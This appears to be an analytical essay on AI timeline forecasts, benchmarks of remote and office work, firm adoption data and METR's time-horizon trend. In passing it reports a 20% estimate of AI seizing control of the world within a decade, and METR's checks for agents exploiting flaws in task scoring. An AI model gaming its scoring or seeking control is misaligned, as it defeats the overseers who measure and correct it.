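AI company leaders gain from predicting rapid progress. Gizmodo notes that Musk's prediction of AGI as early as 2026 came with his assurance to xAI's staff that the company could raise $20 billion to $30 billion a year. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, even though Altman now calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Seeming close to AGI probably also helps a company hire, because many researchers would like to be there when it is achieved.

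Forecasts also help companies influence policy. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei went on to argue that American controls on the export of AI chips were "quite essential". The case for such controls is more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty. He may well favour the controls because he believes his forecast, rather than having invented the forecast to support them.

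It is more worrying when a company grades its own prediction. Amodei could call his prediction about code "absolutely true" because outsiders couldn't see the code. He qualified the claim moments later, but the qualification got much less attention. Redwood Research considers his failure to correct the record worse than the original overconfidence. It recommends placing more trust in the precise claims in Anthropic's *system cards*, the technical documents that accompany new models, because more people check those claims.

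Insiders have an advantage because they see models months before anyone else. Fortune reported that by September 2025 Altman had said OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. An even better example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with an internal version of Claude and announced on 20 November 2026. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge chose a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

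The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and the next day two independent Lean organisations certified it as correct. Nobody therefore has to trust Anthropic about the result, which the company had an obvious motive to promote because it floated on the stock exchange in the same week. However, nobody outside Anthropic could check its figure for the share of its code written by AI.

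The proof also supports Altman's September 2025 forecast about scientific discoveries beyond human reach. He had allowed another couple of years, and a strong candidate arrived after 14 months, so his timing looks good and may even have been too cautious. However, a rival human proof appeared on the same day. If it holds up, people could have proved the result without AI, and it would not have been beyond human reach.

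Amodei told the Council that around 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would help people program and would bring in billions of dollars. Both happened. However, this is his own recollection, and people tend to remember their successes better than their failures.

Company insiders can see unreleased models, which should help them most with predictions about the next few months. Yet Amodei's prediction about code was probably wrong, even if it is read as applying only to his own company over the following six months. Insiders' advantage over everyone else must be even smaller for predictions about 2030.

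### People who have left the companies

If money explained the companies' short timelines, people who had left might give longer ones. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, gave a longer one in late 2025. He complained of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and said "Decade of the Agent" was more accurate than year of the agent. According to Fortune, he joined Anthropic in May 2026, so he now speaks as someone with a stake in the industry.

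Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is at least as optimistic about AI as his old employer. AzerNEWS reports that he told investors in his own hedge fund, Situational Awareness, that AI-powered robots could be mining gold from asteroids by the early 2030s. Through the fund, he still has a financial interest in rapid AI progress.

Redwood Research is a better test because it doesn't sell AI models and takes the technology very seriously. Its post puts the chance that AI systems will seize control of the world within ten years at about 20%. Even so, the post's median date for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032, although a date before 2029 seemed plausible. At the time, Anthropic was predicting powerful AI, which would have to do far more than research engineering, by early 2027. This suggests that someone without the companies'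 incentives can agree with them about where AI is heading and still put the date about five years later. But this is one person's estimate, and Karpathy and Aschenbrenner disagreed even though both had worked at the same company.

### Where the errors fall

The predictions failed for different reasons. Musk was wrong about capability, because AI smarter than any person didn't exist at the end of 2025. Weil was wrong mainly about reliability, since agents could operate a website but couldn't be trusted to finish a task. Altman was wrong about adoption, and admitted in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei's error is harder to classify. Some Anthropic teams reached 90% but most didn't, even though all of them presumably had access to the same models, so the cause was either the kind of code they wrote or how they chose to work.

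This count of misses leaves out Altman's remark about jobs, which was an admission rather than a dated prediction. If we treat his and Weil's statements about agents as one prediction and all of Musk's dates as another, there are three misses, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. All three predictions were too early. That would happen one time in eight if forecasters were as likely to be late as early, so it is only weak evidence of a bias towards early dates. The sample is also skewed towards the boldest predictions, because short deadlines expire first. Amodei also told the Council, with 70% or 80% confidence, that models would be able to do "any remote work that humans do" in two, three or maybe four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029. Nobody can grade that prediction yet.

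The size of the errors is more informative than their number. Amodei's prediction covered one kind of work and was probably too early by months. Musk's covered everything a person can do, and he has pushed back its deadline almost as fast as time has passed. A prediction about every computer-based job is closer to Musk's in breadth, which is a reason to expect a larger error.

The next important deadline is close. Anthropic predicted on its website that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In 2025, Redwood Research worried that the company would be slow to admit it if the prediction was wrong.

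## How much computer work do AI systems do now, in tests and in firms?

The deadlines for the broad predictions about computer work have not passed, but we can already measure how much of that work AI does, and the results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 84.9% on one test of professional work and 6.3% on another, although people compared its output with a professional's in both tests. Firms use AI far less than the higher score would suggest.

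### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed. They bought the projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, and kept 240 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer needed and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features.

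The AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which a majority says yes. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the AI work was bad. Evaluators who rejected everything without looking would have agreed even more often.

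In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so Manus mostly succeeded at the cheaper projects. The evaluators found almost half of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and more than a third incomplete. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had wanted 8 minutes.

By July 2026 the best score was about six times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some news reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators at first graded only 218 of Fable 5's projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before it could finish the rest. Anthropic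 has released newer versions of Fable since July, so the best agent today would probably score higher.

Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the July round they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and added software. Most of the later improvement must therefore have come from better models, the second agent's criticism or the larger budgets.

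Those budgets matter if we want to know whether the work is worth automating. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158} \approx \$950,$$

compared with the average of $633 that the freelancers charged. The true cost was presumably lower, because the Center chose a limit that most projects would not reach. On the other hand, this calculation leaves out the cost of finding the 16 good projects among 84 bad ones.

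### Professional documents

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers work closer to an ordinary office job. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a spreadsheet quote for a client, using a price list and international standards that he must look up. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

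Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that the grader, an expert in the field, sees the task and two deliverables, one by the AI and one by a human expert, and ranks them without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

When the test launched in 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as "approaching" the experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Its *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI designed the test and published all these scores, so independent confirmation would be useful.

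An AI exactly as good as the human experts would score far below 100% on this test, because it would lose about as often as it won. If the graders called 14% of the comparisons ties, as they did for one version of GPT-5.2, it would win 43% and tie 14%, for a score of 57%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, so its deliverables looked considerably better to the graders than an average expert's did. That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 could do 85% of these people's jobs, because somebody had already decided what the task was and collected the files for it.

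The latest GDPval rankings compare AI models only with each other, so they don't show how often a model would beat a human expert. They come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and runs its own version of the test. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are around 26 points each way, so the three are effectively tied.

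Newer models don't always do better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The points work like chess ratings, so Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, which suggests that Astra scored lower because it did less work on each document.

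### Long tasks on a real desktop

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, introduces a test of whether an agent can operate office software through a screen, which neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index was mainly designed to measure. The test has 108 workflows that run across several desktop programs and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The headline result in June 2026 was 20.6% of workflows fully completed. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks were mostly short and narrow.

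Many of the failures involved keeping track of things. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists trouble with following constraints, carrying information between steps, noticing changes that don't appear on the screen, and verifying results. A bookkeeper would make this kind of mistake by forgetting, halfway through the month-end accounts, that one client pays in euros.

Five months later, in November 2026, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* published very different scores, 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But these scores cover only the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, and they include partial credit. An agent that gets most of a workflow right earns most of the marks, whereas the June figure counted only workflows completed in full.

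This makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each workflow had 14 separate requirements and an agent met each of them 89.3% of the time, independently of the others. Its score with partial credit would be 89.3%, and the share of workflows it fully completed would be

$$0.893^{14} \approx 0.205.$$

So 89.3% and 20.6% could describe the same agent. The number 14 is made up for this example, and real mistakes may not be independent. Agents have probably improved since June, but these two figures don't show that they went from doing a fifth of the work to nearly all of it.

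### Why the scores lie so far apart

Brand and Burnham's comparison includes a fourth test, APEX-Agents, which helps distinguish between the possible explanations. Its tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Human time | Information supplied | Usual product | Grading | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours (mean) | Only what the task needs | Office files and text | Experts, blind | 84.9% (April 2026) |
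| APEX-Agents | 2 hours (mean) | Much more than the task needs | Short text answers | AI, using a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | Spread over several programs | Changes to files and settings | Automatic, all or nothing | 20.6% (June 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours (mean) | Only what the task needs | Video, audio, images, 3D models | People, against the freelancer's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |

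Task length doesn't seem to fully explain why scores differ between tests. The Remote Labor Index has by far the longest tasks and the lowest score, but APEX-Agents has much shorter tasks than GDPval, and its best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. They couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does fairly quickly, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours. Length may matter more for similar tasks done in the same way, as on the old and new versions of OSWorld.

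The kind of file involved probably explains more of the low score on the Remote Labor Index. AI systems are much better at text than at video or 3D models. They also had worse tools than the freelancers, because the test computers ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. The score is relevant to a firm that makes advertisements but mostly irrelevant to an accountancy firm.

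Even for office documents, the file type can affect the result. The Decoder (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored fairly high overall on GDPval but lagged far behind people on plain-text tasks, so it must have done better on slides, spreadsheets and other formatted files. It may have been better at making them, but graders may also have liked how its documents looked. Brand and Burnham raise a similar worry, because little is known about how OpenAI got the graders to think like paying customers.

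GDPval is also easier because it gives the agent every file it needs and no others. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the right spreadsheet among duplicates, half-finished drafts and files about other clients, which seems much closer to office work. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, so the extra files can't explain the whole gap between the two tests. None of the tests lets an agent go back and forth with a client about what the client wants, though these discussions take up much of the day in many jobs.

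Partial credit can raise a model's score by tens of points. Journal du Net reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows made by the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis measured 69% on its own version, which gives credit for each objective achieved within a task. Other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the gap. Astra scored 31% on a separate test of reasoning about long professional documents, where Artificial Analysis counted only the attempts that met every criterion.

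The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. On newer models, the judge was more lenient than people were. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in about the right order, so AI grading can be used to compare models even though it can't reliably measure how much of their work is good enough.

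One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge could go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a crude, untextured 3D model that didn't match it. To notice the mismatch, a judge would have to open the 3D model in suitable software and look around, which is the kind of task AI agents are still bad at. In some experiments, an AI model helps to grade its own work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, describes a run of OSWorld 2.0 in which one model served as the agent, as part of the evaluator and as the simulated user.

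The Remote Labor Index leaves out a good deal of remote work, which could bias its score in either direction. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and project management, which AI would probably have done badly, because they involve other people. But they also excluded back-end programming, which AI would probably have done well, because clients can't easily inspect it in a web browser.

A bookkeeper's files are mostly spreadsheets and letters, as in GDPval. But she has to find her information in several programs and a messy shared folder, as in OSWorld 2.0 and APEX-Agents, and a single wrong number can spoil her report. I expect an agent to do much worse than 84.9% on her whole month-end work, but a fair amount better than it would at animating earbuds.

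### What has happened in firms

About 22% of US firms used AI in July 2026, up from about 18% in November 2025, according to a regular Census Bureau survey that asked the same question both times. If AI could already do most office work cheaply, we might expect nearly every firm to use it. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI could be much higher. But the 22% also includes firms that use AI very little, such as those that only have a chatbot write an occasional advertisement.

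Large firms have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The effect may have grown at firms that already had one, which this figure wouldn't show, and new projects tend to cost money before they save any. Still, if agents were replacing large amounts of paid work, more firms should be reporting an effect by now.

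Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises Upwork, describes much the same pattern in a press release by the company (Upwork, 2026). He and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, most of whose firms "reported little measurable impact from AI so far".

Upwork is a good place to look for early effects of AI because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. Most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index also came from there. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang studied about 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand had fallen by about 7% in the work most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. We'd expect this if clients thought AI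 had made the cheaper freelancers good enough.

A drop of 7% in more than three years since ChatGPT appeared is real but modest, and other freelancers have gained work. Upwork reports that the number of contracts for AI-generated content and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Multiplying the two gives

$$1.90 \times 0.87 \approx 1.65,$$

so clients spent about 65% more in total on this work even as each piece got cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study carried out with Upwork, likewise found larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI. Both companies have an interest in good news of this sort. Upwork takes its income from freelance work, and OpenAI would rather not be known for destroying it.

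The most widely discussed evidence of lost jobs concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford began tracking them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement of workers by AI, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This makes sense if AI is best at the well-specified tasks that firms give to beginners, while older colleagues spend more time deciding what those tasks should be.

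But remote work could produce the same gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also the jobs that went remote after 2020. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to someone who knows the work, and a manager whose team is at home may prefer to hire people who don't need teaching. In that case, young people would have trouble getting hired as bookkeepers even without ChatGPT.

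We could separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If firms have stopped hiring beginners only for the jobs where AI can do more of the work, AI is the likelier cause. The timing also helps, because remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it isn't decisive, since firms might have taken a couple of years to discover that their new remote employees weren't learning much. The explanations could also both be partly true, so the 19% is better treated as an upper estimate of AI's effect on these workers.

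### Why firms use less than AI can do

Some of the gap comes from the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person $h$ hours, an AI does it acceptably with probability $p$, and it takes $c$ hours to find out whether it did. If the person has to start again after every failure, trying the AI first saves time only when

$$c < p\,h.$$

With a success rate of 84.9%, an AI system is worth trying on a typical seven-hour GDPval task if checking its work takes less than 5.9 hours. Few people would need that long, so on these numbers, firms should be giving such tasks to AI as fast as they can. Even on the Remote Labor Index, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time would be worth trying on an 11.5-hour project if checking took less than 1.8 hours, and the evaluators took 11 minutes on average.

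However, the evaluators could compare the AI's work with a finished, professional version of the same project, which a client who needed the AI wouldn't have. A document can also win a comparison on GDPval and still contain errors. For example, a quote can look more professional than the expert's but include a wrong price, and someone may have to look up every price again to find it. In that case $c$ is nearly as large as $h$, and the firm saves very little.

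Some mistakes also cost more than others. If one tax return in a hundred contained an undetected error that cost the client $20,000, the average loss would be $200 per return, which could easily be more than the firm saved by using AI. Human accountants make expensive errors too, but the profession has insurance and long experience of settling who pays. Some newer tests take the severity of mistakes into account. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives an otherwise perfect document no credit if it contains a significant invented fact.

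Firms have to do integration work that is already done in a test, where someone has installed the software, collected the files and given the agent permission to use them. For example, someone at the firm has to connect the agent to the payroll system, decide whether it may make payments, and get it working with old software that only one employee understands. Most of this work has to be done once for each firm, no matter how good the model is. Brand and Burnham also point out that test tasks are isolated from a company's policies, processes and strategy.

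A lot of that knowledge isn't written down. The bookkeeper may know that one supplier always sends its December invoice twice, and that the owner wants to hear about late payers before anyone writes to them. An agent can learn these things if people tell it, but people often don't realise they know them until the agent makes a mistake.

Laws also limit how much of this work firms can automate. In many countries, only a licensed auditor can sign a large company's audit, and only a qualified lawyer can represent a client in most courts. Even if an AI did the rest of an audit, the firm would still have to employ an auditor to sign it. She would want to read it first, because she could lose her licence if it were wrong.

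Better models would help with some of these obstacles more than others. A more reliable agent would make fewer mistakes for people to look for, and a more capable one might connect itself to the old payroll program or notice the duplicate invoice. But even a perfect agent couldn't sign an audit until legislators changed the rules, and firms would have to keep checking its work for a while before they knew it was perfect.

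### Possible to automate, or fully automated

Suleyman predicts that AI will fully automate most tasks in white-collar computer work by August 2027. If this means that firms will have automated those tasks by then, it is almost certainly wrong. If adoption keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, fewer than 30% of US firms will be using AI in August 2027, even for small things. Adoption could speed up, but the increase would have to be enormous, and firms would also have to stop supervising most of what AI does.

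The prediction is much more plausible as a claim about what AI will be *able* to do. Someone who trusts GDPval could argue that AI can already produce documents when given clear instructions. The obvious reply is that writing those instructions is part of the work. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI got top scores on all these tests, people would still plan, delegate and check, much as programmers now do with coding agents. In their view, AI would change how people do these jobs but could not simply take their place.

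Suppose by August 2027 an AI can do each of the bookkeeper's 20 month-end steps, but she still tells it what to do and reads through the results. Suleyman could fairly say that AI had reached human-level performance on all 20 steps, though the bookkeeper could correctly reply that none of them was fully automated. If reading through the results took her three of the original five days, her employer would save only two days' work. The Census Bureau's adoption figure doesn't measure how common this is. Finding out would require asking firms how much of the AI's work they use without anyone reviewing it.

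## What does the growing length of tasks that AI can finish say about dates?

To predict when AI will be able to do a whole job, forecasters need a measure that has risen steadily for years and has some connection to work, rather than a test score from a single month. They most often use METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The best model's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023 and about 12 hours in February 2026. At that rate it would soon reach a month, which seems to be good evidence for the companies' predictions.

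### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times (for example, 2 hours if the times are 1 hour and 4 hours). For some tasks METR has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate.

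An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks in six separate runs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes earlier rounds with about eight runs per task. A program scores the results, and METR looks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. People review these runs and correct the scores.

Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes this with a curve,

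$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, and $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that make the curve fit the agent's results best. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. A large $b$ means that success falls abruptly as tasks get longer, so the two horizons lie close together.

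METR does this for each leading model and plots the horizons against release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has been doubling at fairly regular intervals.

A horizon of, say, 2 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so an agent's chance at a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

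### Why the doubling times differ

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. When METR added that model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

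In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays any extrapolated date by a couple of months at most.

The choice of starting date matters much more. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, but about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Anthropic uses a doubling time of four months.

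The faster pace may not last. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. Companies could expand this kind of training quickly at first because they started from a small base. Once it takes up a large share of their compute, they can't keep expanding it at the same rate.

Growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish shows no sign of slowing yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling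 every 3.6 months.

The length of tasks that AI can finish grew from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. That is 1.7 doublings, or about one every four months. The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but a doubling time of seven months now looks too long.

### From 12 hours to a month or a year

A work-month is about 167 hours, so a 12-hour horizon has to double

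$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

times to reach it. A work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. Counting forward from February 2026 gives these dates for the 50% horizon:

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

If we start instead from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and use the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, we get April 2027 for month-long tasks and May 2028 for year-long tasks. These dates are close to those in the four-month row.

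The starting point is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range would put a month-long horizon between July 2026 and October 2027, though July 2026 now looks much too early because Astra was still at about a week. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the figures for how long humans take on them were more often guesses. Her colleague David Rein also called the measurement "extremely noisy," as Lee reports.

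*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from a doubling time of about three months and concludes that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that require several months of expert work. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. This forecast is surprisingly late, because if the length of tasks AI can finish started at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every three months, it would reach roughly five years of work by mid-2028.

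Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative, so they may have wanted a large margin for error. They may also have had a higher success rate in mind. METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 27 minutes. If that doubled every three months, it would reach nearly four work-months by mid-2028, which fits their conclusion well. This is a guess, because they don't state a success rate.

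Anthropic's extrapolation is also cautious. The company expects that, if the trend holds, AI could at some point in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. With Anthropic's doubling time of four months, the length of tasks AI can finish would grow from about two work-weeks at the start of 2027 to more than three months by the end of the year.

### Will the trend continue?

The best argument for the trend is that predictions based on it have erred on the slow side. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by November METR's estimate was about a work week, at the top of her range. Extending the long-run trend to the end of the year would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Musk and Amodei, by contrast, predicted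 things too early.

The trend has also weakened an older argument for long timelines. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's results didn't point to AGI within five years and were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. At the time, the best model in METR's paper could do tasks of about an hour and a half by Anthropic's figure, and a seven-month doubling time would have put month-long tasks in early 2029. That milestone now looks likely to arrive in 2027. A month-long horizon isn't AGI, so the point about misreading the results still holds, but the evidence against aggressive forecasts is now much weaker.

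METR's timing of people is a more serious weakness. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on an extremely small and biased sample of human testers. If those people were unusually slow or fast, every horizon would be wrong. The doubling time would be less affected, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

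ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by redoing the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time is four months. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

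If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

The trend so far doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and it has seen no slowing. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. Anthropic accepts that the trend could become an S-curve, for example because of shortages of chips or electricity, though it considers a stall unlikely.

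Growth could also speed up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the length of tasks that AI can finish followed the same pattern, extrapolating from earlier years would give dates that are too late.

### An even chance is not enough

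A firm wouldn't give a month's work to an agent that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to jobs than the 50% horizon. How much shorter it is depends on when agents fail during a task.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

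$$P = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would finish a 24-hour task 25% of the time and a 48-hour task only 6% of the time. To find the 80% horizon, we set $P$ to 0.8:

$$t_{80} = h\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32\,h.$$

But METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% reliability and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of only 0.09. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. All three models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

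Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

$$P = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

This formula is the same as Ord's when $\kappa$ is 1. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the agent's chance of failing in the next hour falls the longer it has gone without failing. Hamilton estimated a $\kappa$ of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. People seem to learn a task as they go, so if they get through the first part, they often finish. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right about the falling failure rate, though the two formulas fit the available data about equally well.

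Ord's and Hamilton's formulas differ most on very long and very short tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, Ord's formula gives a 1 in 15,000 chance of finishing a month-long project, while Hamilton's, with $\kappa = 0.7$, gives about 1 in 80. But Hamilton's formula predicts lower reliability on short tasks, with the agent reaching 99% only on tasks of less than 2 minutes, compared with 10 minutes under Ord's. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

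The ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.48, well below Hamilton's range for models. This probably has more to do with the tasks than with Opus 4.5 learning on the job. Some short tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than their length. Opus 4.5 succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only about a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. A curve fitted to such uneven results is very flat, which lowers the 80% horizon.

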